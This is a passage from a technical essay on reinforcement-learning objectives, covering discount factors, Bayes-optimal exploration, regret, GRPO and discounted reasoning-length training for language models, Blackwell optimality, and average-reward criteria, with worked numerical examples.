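Leaving out the factor can lead the agent to the worst possible policy. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, γ is 0 and a single parameter controls the agent's choice at every step. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 on the first step, −2 on the second and 100 later on. Action 2 gives −1, then 2, then −100. Always choosing action 1 is better, whether one counts only the first reward or all of them. The correct gradient at γ = 0 uses only the first step and favours action 1. Without the factor, the second step counts as much as the first. The difference in reward there is twice as large and favours action 2, so training drives the agent towards always choosing action 2.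 Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar cases exist at γ = 0.99 when runs are long.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the uncorrected update still converges to the optimal J when the policy has separate parameters for every state. They assume exact average updates and that the agent can start in any state. This result differs from the earlier one because the states don't share parameters, so the missing factor only changes how quickly the policy improves in each state. When states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, improving the policy in one state can worsen it in another, and the factor helps determine which state is favored.

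Wang and colleagues also show that the error shrinks as γ approaches 1, and cite experiments in which PPO, a widely used algorithm, did better on some tasks without the correction. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) suggests treating the common update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted sum, with an error at most proportional to 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 as the step sizes shrink, the method regains the usual guarantees for that sum. On this reading, γ is a setting that reduces noise but adds some bias, rather than part of the goal. Baxter and Bartlett used a discount in the same way when their objective was the average reward per step.

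So saying that a trained agent "maximises J" is often imprecise. Papers define J at a stated γ, but researchers often care about the undiscounted total. The update usually raises both, but in general it isn't the gradient of either. This problem disappears at γ = 1. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas limit their claim to the basic update, excluding the complete algorithms built around it, and say that it doesn't hold in every environment.

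### When the environment is unknown

Designers add random actions to Q-learning because learning fails without them. J, as defined so far, gives no reason for these actions, because it is the expected return in one particular environment, and the best policy for that environment does not need to gather information about it. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) calls maximising expected return ill-posed when the environment is unknown.

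The remedy is to include the uncertainty in the average. Suppose the agent begins with a probability w(e) for each environment e that it thinks possible, and let Jₑ(π) be the expected return of policy π in e. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ w(e) × Jₑ(π)

and the policy may depend on the agent's whole history. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, use the standard term for a policy that maximises this average, which is Bayes-optimal.

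For example, suppose a safe option pays 0.5 at every step. An untried option pays either 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or 0 every time. On the next step alone, the untried option is worth 0.4, so it looks worse. With γ = 0.9, the possible plans are worth:

- always the safe option: 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5
- always the untried option: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- try the untried option once, then keep the better one: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.7

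Trying it once is the best plan, and waiting only lowers the value (waiting one step first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.7 = 6.53 instead of 6.7). For a general γ, trying is worth (0.4 + 0.3γ)/(1 − γ) and the safe option is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so trying is better whenever γ is above 1/3. Exploration follows from the objective itself, without an added bonus for curiosity, because information leads to reward later.

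To follow the plan, the agent has to remember what reward the untried option gave. A memoryless policy can only mix the two options in fixed proportions, which is worth at most 5. The previous section's theorem that memory gives no advantage assumes that the agent can see the full state, but here the agent can't see which environment it is in. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) notes that the theory applies again once the agent's beliefs become part of the state. The example then has three states: "not yet tried" (worth 6.7), "gives 1" (worth 10), and "gives 0" (worth 5). Researchers call the enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and ordinary Bellman equations solve it.

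*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't explore to resolve uncertainty that has no bearing on future returns. If a third option gave a reward of either 0 or 0.3, the agent would never try it, and would never learn which. More worryingly, the agent can also miss valuable options. With γ = 0.3, it keeps choosing the safe option forever, even though there is a 40% chance that something twice as good is available.

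The prior matters just as much. At γ = 0.9, an agent will never choose the untried option if it starts with a probability below 1/11, or about 9%, that the option is good, even if the option is in fact good. AIXI, a theoretical agent described in a later section, starts with a prior over all computable environments. Fellows and colleagues call the dilemma between exploring and exploiting a "pathology" of methods that don't use a prior to average over environments. That seems right, but somebody still has to choose the prior, and a bad choice can lose as much reward as exploring badly.

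The best plan is also hard to compute. An agent with two actions, each with two possible outcomes, can have about a trillion different histories after 20 steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the number of states in the enlarged problem grows exponentially with the planning horizon, which rules out exact solutions for large problems. A popular shortcut is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. In the example, an agent that made a new draw at every step would try the untried option with probability 0.4 each time until it knew the answer. This strategy is worth about 6.48, compared with 6.7 for the best plan.

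### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. In the example, the informed agent immediately picks the better option and gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average. With its best plan, the learner gets 6.7 on average, so its expected regret is 0.3. All of this loss comes from the cases in which the untried option gives no reward and the learner loses 0.5 finding that out. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states the general rule that a Bayes-optimal policy can't do better than a policy that is optimal for the known environment, so an agent can have some regret without having made a mistake.

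Researchers usually measure regret without a discount and study how it grows with the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the learner that tries once still has an expected regret of 0.3, while always choosing the safe option has an expected regret of 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 200. An agent that knows the answer but keeps choosing at random on 10% of steps picks the worse option on 5% of all steps and loses about 25. Its regret keeps growing as long as it runs, so exploration should fade as the agent learns. A later section discusses whether a definition of intelligence should count this kind of learning or only the final policy.

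### Language models

Training a language model on problems with checkable answers is an unusually simple case. Each token is an action, and the reward comes at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that the environment adds no randomness, because the next state is the old text with the new token attached. Apart from the choice of prompt, all the randomness that J averages over comes from the policy. The discount factor γ is usually 1, so leaving it out changes nothing.

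DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known example. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. The model learned to reason well, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) its text was hard to read and mixed languages, neither of which affected whether an answer was correct. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language.

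The GRPO algorithm (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard formula for an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 2 out of 8 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. The update then makes every token of the correct answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. The group average serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need to train a separate value function. The full method also limits the size of each change.

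Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that plain REINFORCE raises J, which for right-or-wrong rewards is the average probability of a correct answer. GRPO instead raises, approximately, the average of the arcsine of that probability's square root. The two can disagree. Consider two models and two questions:

| | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | J | GRPO's score (scaled to run from 0 to 1) |
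|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model Y | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | about 0.30 |

Model X scores higher under J, and model Y scores higher under GRPO. A model that answered every question correctly every time would maximise both objectives, so the choice between them matters only when a model falls short of that, as real models do. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to plain J, though they don't claim it is harmful.

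They also stress that the base model must already succeed some of the time. If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 8 answers has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a correct one. This is the exploration problem again. Most language-model training explores by randomly sampling tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets through 50 steps without an error only about 8% of the time.

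Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, argue that the usual objective also gives a model no reason to explore after training. A model that has found the answers to its training problems can maximise J by reciting them. They propose averaging over possible environments, as in the example of the untried option, where each candidate answer represents a different environment. In their illustration, four answers are equally likely to be right. A policy that can't react to what it finds succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that can test an answer, go back and try another always succeeds.

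The illustration assumes that the model learns whether each attempt was right, but on a new problem nobody tells it, so it has to judge for itself. Even so, models that Zhang and colleagues trained in this way did better on several mathematics benchmarks than models trained with GRPO, and used up to 50% fewer tokens. How often a model went back over its work had little to do with how well it did.

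## What the discount factor does to an agent's choices

γ determined whether the agent turned left or right in the fork example, and whether it explored at all in the example of the untried option. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away has about half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away has about 0.004% of that weight. A reward of 1 now is therefore worth as much as a reward of about 23,000 that comes 1,000 steps later. Whether this is sensible depends on what γ is supposed to represent.

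### Three readings of γ

On the first reading, the discount factor is a purely mathematical device that keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Any γ below 1 does this, so this reading gives no reason to choose 0.99 over 0.5.

On the second reading, γ is the probability that the process continues after each step. Suppose rewards keep their full weight, but the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The agent is certain to get the first reward, gets the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected total is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, which is the discounted return. The expected number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Researchers often call this number the effective horizon, although in this example the rewards after the first 100 steps still carry about 37% of the total weight.

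The third way to read the discount factor is as impatience. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a destination. Without a discount, the agent has no reason to hurry, because the reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 10 steps lowers the discounted reward to about 0.90, and a delay of 100 steps lowers it to about 0.37.

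On any of these readings, the right γ depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, a robot that acts ten times a second gives a reward 7 seconds away half the weight of an immediate one. For a robot that acts once a minute, the same is true of a reward 69 minutes away. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) compares this to the difference between monthly and annual interest rates. Small changes in γ matter a lot when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward of 1 per step from 100 to 111.

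Zhao thinks γ should ideally come from the task. If researchers choose γ to reduce noise in learning, as in the previous section, it describes neither the task nor anyone's impatience.

### Why the weights are geometric

The formula comes from economics. Paul Samuelson proposed a discounted sum of utilities in 1937, in a paper economists usually regard as the foundation of the theory. Fiévet (2022) agrees in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, but points out that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility and dealt with choices over time only indirectly. According to Pitis, Tjalling Koopmans was the first to derive discounted utility from axioms, in 1960.

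In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied whether people who make the best plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow. For example, suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) instead of γᵗ, and must choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes one step later. The table shows how much each is worth to the agent as the rewards get closer.

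| Steps until the 10 is available | 10, weight 1/(1 + t) | 15, weight 1/(1 + t) | 10, γ = 0.9 | 15, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 12.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

With weights of 1/(1 + t), the agent plans to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 when it becomes available. With γ = 0.9, it always prefers the 15. A less patient agent with γ = 0.6 would always prefer the 10, since 0.6 × 15 is 9.

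Geometric weights have this property because each step that passes multiplies the value of both rewards by 1/γ, so their order never changes. No other weights that depend only on the delay can guarantee this. The trade-off between two neighbouring steps stays the same as they approach only if the ratio of their weights is the same at every delay. If that ratio is γ and an immediate reward has a weight of 1, the weights must be 1, γ, γ² and so on.

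The Bellman equation relies on the same property. It treats everything after the first reward as γ times the return from the next state. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the later rewards contribute R₂/2 + R₃/3 + …, which isn't a fixed multiple of R₂ + R₃/2 + …, the return that the agent will care about one step later. (These weights also fail to keep the sum finite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.)

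According to Strotz, an agent whose plans are inconsistent has two options. It can commit in advance, so that it can't change its mind later, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow.

The inconsistency comes from restarting the weights at every step, which can be a mistake under the survival reading. Suppose an agent doesn't know its chance of surviving each step and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average of γᵗ over those values is exactly 1/(1 + t). But surviving ten steps is evidence that the chance is high, so the agent then gives a reward one step away a weight of 11/12 rather than 1/2. The 15 is now worth 13.75, and the agent waits for it as planned.

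Weights that fall in this way are called hyperbolic, and they fit the behaviour of people and animals better than geometric weights do. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that the standard model of discounted utility "has little empirical support" as a description of how people behave. Pitis replies that people often behave irrationally, so their behaviour doesn't settle how an agent ought to discount. That seems right, but it also means the case for geometric weights depends on how much one values consistency.

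### Discounts that depend on the situation

An agent can be consistent even if its γ varies. Pitis starts from seven axioms about rational preferences. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is that the agent is indifferent between policies that lead to the same process. The sixth, dynamic consistency, is that the agent ranks its future plans the same way just before and just after taking an action. The seventh is that changing what happens after n steps matters less and less as n grows.

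Dynamic consistency is what produces the discount. If the agent's utilities before and after an action rank all plans (and all lotteries over plans) in the same way, they can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. So

U before the action = R + Γ × (expected U after the action)

The constant R acts as the reward and the multiplier Γ as the discount. Both can depend on the state and action, and the axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

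In Pitis's main example, an agent walks along a cliff for ever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Someone assigns these utilities:

- staying on one path for ever: 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path, 100 on the low path
- starting on the high path: 70 for jumping down twice without delay, 60 for waiting one step first
- starting on the middle path: 80 for jumping down at once, 70 for waiting one step first

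No constant γ fits all these numbers if there is one state for each path. At γ = 0.9, the reward for a step on the high path would have to be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever would be worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. The reward for a step on the middle path would have to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever would be worth −20. The middle path therefore ranks above the high path, although their intended utilities are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path. Pitis shows that the order is wrong for every γ below 1. Letting the discount vary solves the problem. For example, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step on the high path give 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

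The discount can even exceed 1 in places. Suppose that the agent slips down to the middle path half the time when it tries to stay on the high path, and that the discount for trying is 1.2. If it jumps down to the low path after slipping, its utility U satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because the agent is certain to slip eventually. Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein ruled out discounts above 1 by assuming that the agent has bounded utilities for every imaginable sequence of events, including staying on the high path for ever. Pitis objects that an agent doesn't need preferences about sequences that can't happen, just as a chess player doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move every turn.

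A constant discount still does better than the cliff example suggests. For any set of preferences that satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any γ below 1, Pitis proves that there is exactly one reward function that gives the optimal policy and its actions their correct values. On the cliff, the constant-γ model correctly tells the agent to jump down at once. It goes wrong only in ranking worse policies. This matters when an agent can't find the best policy and has to settle for another, which is the usual situation in large problems. (A later section discusses temporal indifference, an axiom about delay that Bowling and colleagues use.)

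*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives a more practical reason to vary the discount. If each transition between states has its own discount, a designer can define many tasks in the same environment without changing it. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, because later rewards don't count. If a task should end with some probability on a transition, the discount for that transition is 1 minus that probability.

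White tests this with a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off. Turns carry an extra penalty, which doubles with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the agent treats the pickup as the end of the task. It avoids turns on the way to the passenger, ends up facing the wrong way, and has to make heavily penalized turns afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the agent takes some account of the later penalties and approaches from a better direction, for a total of −7.7.

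In a third version, White attaches the discount of 0 to a state (the taxi being at the pickup point with a passenger on board) instead of to the act of picking someone up. The agent collects the passenger, then repeatedly drives away and comes straight back, never reaching the destination. Each time it comes back, the discount removes all later negative rewards from the total, so going back scores better than driving to the destination. Researchers still study discounts that depend on the state, as in *AdaGamma* (2026), but the taxi example shows that a badly placed discount can easily change the task.

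### Goals that the agent never reaches

A constant discount can have the same effect. Suppose an agent pays 1 per step until it reaches its goal, and it can get there only through a gate with a toll of 11. Without a discount, waiting forever costs an infinite amount, so the agent should pay the toll. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever costs only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent never pays the toll. It would do so only if γ were above 10/11, or about 0.91.

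This happens even though the agent's plans are consistent. Paying the toll after one step of waiting costs 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9, which is less than the 11 it costs to pay at once. Waiting two steps costs 10.81, and each further delay lowers the cost toward 10. The agent's best plan from the start is therefore never to pay, so it isn't repeatedly postponing a payment it had planned to make.

Georgiev and colleagues give an example without a toll. A robot moves left or right along a row of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, and moving left at position 0 leaves the robot where it is. Going from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is

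1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 4 + 0.6561 × 5 ≈ 11.43

while pushing against the left-hand end for ever costs 10, so the robot stays there. It starts going to the goal only when γ is above about 0.916.

They also prove that whenever an agent could reach its goal but could also loop, some combination of positive costs and a discount makes looping for ever the best policy. They call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" that may suit financial markets but is dangerous in robotics, where costs such as time and energy are real. They prefer to add up the true costs and stop counting once the robot reaches its goal. For tasks with no end, an alternative is to optimise the average cost per step, which the next section discusses.

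This criticism is strongest when γ has no basis in the task. If the process had a 10% chance of ending after each step, the agent at the gate would expect to make only 10 more payments, and refusing a toll of 11 would be correct. That justification doesn't apply to the robot in the row, because its designer chose γ = 0.9 only to keep the sum finite.

### Blackwell optimality

In each of these examples, the agent behaves well once γ is close enough to 1. In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell formalized this idea. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal for every γ between that threshold and 1. Paying the toll is Blackwell optimal because it is best for every γ above 10/11. Moving to B in the earlier two-room example is also Blackwell optimal. Moving is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) and staying in A is worth 1/(1 − γ), so moving is best whenever γ is above 0.5.

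Blackwell optimality avoids the need to justify a particular γ, and it can distinguish between policies even when their undiscounted rewards sum to infinity. In the two-room example, staying and moving both earn an infinite total without a discount, but only moving is Blackwell optimal.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists when there are finitely many policies and every run has a limited length. The difference between two policies' expected returns is then a polynomial in γ, such as the 2γ² − 1 that separates the two paths in the fork. A polynomial that is not always zero equals zero at only finitely many points. Once γ is above the last of these points for every pair of policies, their ranking stays the same. In these tasks, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest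 undiscounted return.

Finding the threshold is harder. Ayoub and colleagues adapt a formula by Grand-Clément and Petrik that gives a safe value of γ for any problem, but it is extremely conservative. For the two rooms, it guarantees only that a γ above about 0.999999995 is safe, although any γ above 0.5 would work.

### Discounting in language-model training

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all software for training language models with reinforcement learning sets γ to 1. A lower γ would make the same correct answer worth less the longer it took to write. Developers who want shorter responses usually change the reward instead. For example, the ThinkPrune method gives no reward to responses above a certain length and lowers that limit during training. Yang and colleagues say that using γ to shorten responses is largely unexplored.

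Ayoub and colleagues tried it. They trained four language models on mathematics problems with GRPO, with and without a discount. In the discounted version, a correct answer earns γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. To see how this can go right or wrong, compare three made-up policies:

| Policy | Chance of a correct answer | Reasoning tokens | J at γ = 0.9999 | J at γ = 0.999 |
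|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 90% | 500 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Short | 80% | 100 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

At γ = 0.9999, the best policy is as accurate as the long one and uses half as many tokens. At γ = 0.999, the short policy is best, even though it makes twice as many mistakes. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, reaches correct answers in the fewest steps on average.

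When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The models sometimes left out the tags that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from the ends of long numbers. So the researchers discounted only the reasoning, and did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. They also kept each update close to a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Since shorter answers provide less training data, they had the discounted models generate more answers where necessary.

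For each model and set of problems, they considered the values of γ that kept training accuracy at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses. These are some of the results on test problems:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
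| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these rows, with little change in accuracy on most tests. The apparently large improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers per attempt at the test, which has only 30 problems.

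Ayoub and colleagues argue that their theory casts doubt on the idea that shorter reasoning must reduce accuracy. The theorem supports a somewhat weaker claim, because it guarantees shorter reasoning only among policies that tie for the highest accuracy. If another thousand tokens raised accuracy by even a tenth of a percentage point, the Blackwell-optimal policy would use them. The evidence that models can use fewer tokens without losing accuracy therefore comes from the experiments. In a further test on a smaller model, lowering γ reliably shortened the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

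A small penalty per token has almost the same effect on correct answers as the discount, since γᴷ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)K when γ is near 1. But the penalty also makes long wrong answers score worse than short ones, whereas under the discount a wrong answer earns 0 for correctness regardless of its length.

The right discount factor γ depends on how much the model writes. γ has to be about 0.9995 for a correct answer to keep 90% of its reward after 200 tokens. For a model that writes 23,000 tokens per problem, as DeepSeek-R1 does on hard mathematics, it has to be about 0.999995.

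## Average reward as the objective for agents that never stop

The main rival to expected discounted reward is average reward, which scores a policy by its long-run reward per step. Under this objective, the agent at the toll gate should pay the toll. It refused to pay 11 because, at γ = 0.9, paying 1 per step for ever has a discounted cost of only 10. But waiting has a long-run cost of 1 per step, while an agent that pays the toll and reaches its goal pays nothing afterwards, so its long-run cost per step is 0.

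### Average reward and differential values

The average reward of a policy, r(π), is its expected reward per step over a run that goes on without limit:

r(π) = the limit, as n grows, of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]/n

Average reward counts early and late rewards equally. In an example from *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an agent loops through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. It gets a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two, so its average reward is 1.

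The average is 1 from every state of the loop. As Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, point out, average reward therefore carries no information about which states are better to be in. Yet an agent in A is about to get 3, and an agent in B has just missed it. The differential value of a state captures this by adding up how far each reward is above or below the average:

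ṽ(s) = E[(R₁ − r) + (R₂ − r) + (R₃ − r) + …]

Starting from A, the terms 2, −1, −1 repeat forever, so the running total cycles through 2, 1, 0 and never settles. In such cases the value is the average of the running total, which is 1 for A. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C.

Differential values satisfy a Bellman equation with no discount and with r subtracted from the reward: ṽ(s) = E[R₁ − r + ṽ(S₁)]. For A, the right-hand side is 3 − 1 + (−1) = 1, which equals ṽ(A).

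To connect the two objectives, split each reward into the average and the difference from it. The averages contribute r + γr + γ²r + …, which is r/(1 − γ), so

Vπ(s) = r/(1 − γ) + E[(R₁ − r) + γ(R₂ − r) + …]

As γ approaches 1, the second part approaches the differential value, which is a fixed number. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ therefore leaves r plus a term that shrinks to zero, so (1 − γ)Vπ(s) tends to the average reward. These are the values for the loop:

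| γ | Discounted values of A, B, C | Minus 1/(1 − γ) | Times (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 | 1.23, 0.79, 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 | 1.11, 0.90, 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 99.00, 100.00 | 1.01, −1.00, 0.00 | 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 |

The third column approaches the differential values and the last column approaches the average reward.

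### When no policy is best

The guarantee that some policy is best from every state assumes that the agent can choose its action in each state separately. With function approximation, the agent has fewer parameters than there are states, so it may be unable to represent that policy.

Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting fails as an objective for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Examples include routing internet packets and controlling the temperature of a data centre. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. When the agent can't represent such a policy, there may be no best policy, by this definition, among those it can represent.

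For example, suppose a machine works alternating day and night shifts, one step each, and can't tell them apart. Setting 1 earns 2 by day and 0 at night. Setting 2 earns 0 by day and 1.9 at night. The best policy would switch settings every shift, but the machine has to treat both shifts alike. At γ = 0.9, its options are:

| Policy | Value from a day shift | Value from a night shift | Average reward |
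|---|---|---|---|
| Always setting 1 | 10.53 | 9.47 | 1 |
| Always setting 2 | 9 | 10 | 0.95 |

Each policy has the higher value in one of the two states. Choosing between the settings at random doesn't give a policy that is best in both, because using setting 1 more often raises the day value and lowers the night value. Each policy therefore has two values, but an optimisation problem needs a single number for each candidate.

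One could combine the two by averaging them, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Naik and colleagues credit Sutton and Barto with the identity that shows what happens:

Σ d(s) × Vπ(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends in state s. If we draw the starting state with these probabilities, every later state has the same probabilities. The expected reward is therefore r at every step, and the expected discounted sum is r/(1 − γ). In the example, the machine spends half its time in each state, so setting 1 scores (10.53 + 9.47)/2 = 10 and setting 2 scores (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. These scores are the average rewards divided by 1 − γ = 0.1.

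The factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies every policy's score equally, so γ does not affect the ranking. Even γ = 0 would give the same order. In the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) concludes that the discount is part of the solution method, not the problem.

Q-learning does not maximise average reward at every γ. The 2019 paper has an example like the fork, except that the agent returns to the choice repeatedly. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives 2 later. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the choice, and the reward of 2 comes on the last step. Going right then averages 0.4 per step and going left 0.2. But at γ = 0.5, the discounted value at the choice is 1.03 for left and only 0.13 for right, so Q-learning goes left. The identity still holds, because the discounted value averaged over the five states on each route is 0.4 for left and 0.8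 for right. However, Q-learning compares actions in one state at a time rather than comparing these averages.

### Does a fixed start rescue the discount?

J(π), as defined at the beginning, weights the value of each state by the probability of starting there. It therefore gives each policy a single number, even when the best policy depends on the starting state. If the machine starts on a day shift, J is 10.53 for setting 1 and 9 for setting 2, so setting 1 is best. If it starts on a night shift, setting 2 is best.

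Naik and colleagues anticipated this reply. In an endless task, the agent may never return to its starting state, so they see no reason to give that state special weight. A machine that maximises J will choose setting 2, and earn 0.05 less per step for ever, only because it started at night.

As with the toll, this reply is convincing when γ has no basis in the task. But if the machine had a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each shift, the task would not be endless, and setting 2 would be the right choice after a night start. The paper's title therefore goes too far. Discounted control from a fixed start is an optimisation problem, though often not the one the designer of an endless task wants to solve. The argument also doesn't apply to episodic tasks, including the training of language models on responses that end.

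Another possible reply is to raise γ until the start no longer matters. In the example, setting 1 is best from both shifts once γ is above 0.95. But in a real task, the threshold depends on an environment that the agent doesn't know. *RVI-SAC* (2024), which adapts a popular deep-learning algorithm to average reward, cites a finding by Dewanto and Gallagher that a γ high enough to be safe can slow learning, while a lower one can lead to a worse policy.

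Later work on continuing tasks has often accepted the 2019 argument. Examples include *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) and Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which studies algorithms that set prices for two competing firms in a simulation. Frick calculates that a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour would reduce the weight on profits a year away to about 10⁻⁷⁷, which no firm would want. Trained on average reward, the algorithms could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for earlier Q-learning agents. Frick's algorithms also used neural networks and continuous prices, so the faster convergence can't be attributed to the change of objective alone.

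### What average reward ignores and assumes

Rewards over any finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average. The agent at the gate would therefore pay a toll of a billion to avoid losing 1 per step, and it would get the same score whether it paid at once or waited a million steps first. Differential values can break that tie. With a toll of 11, paying at once is worth −11 and waiting a million steps first is worth −1,000,011. The agent would still pay the billion, because differential values only decide between policies with the same average. Whether paying a billion is sensible depends on whether the agent really will run forever.

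The limit in the definition may also not exist. Suppose a policy earns 0 for one step, 1 for the next 10, 0 for the next 100, and so on. Its running average swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever.

In some environments, the agent can make a mistake that it can never undo. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of Hopper, a simulated robot that can't get up once it has fallen. No algorithm can guarantee a good policy in such an environment, since the agent may make the mistake before it has learned to avoid it. This is a problem for any objective, but especially for average reward. At γ = 0.9, a fall on step 100 barely changes the discounted return from the start, whereas the average reward becomes whatever the robot earns after falling. Researchers therefore usually also assume that the environment is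 weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good.

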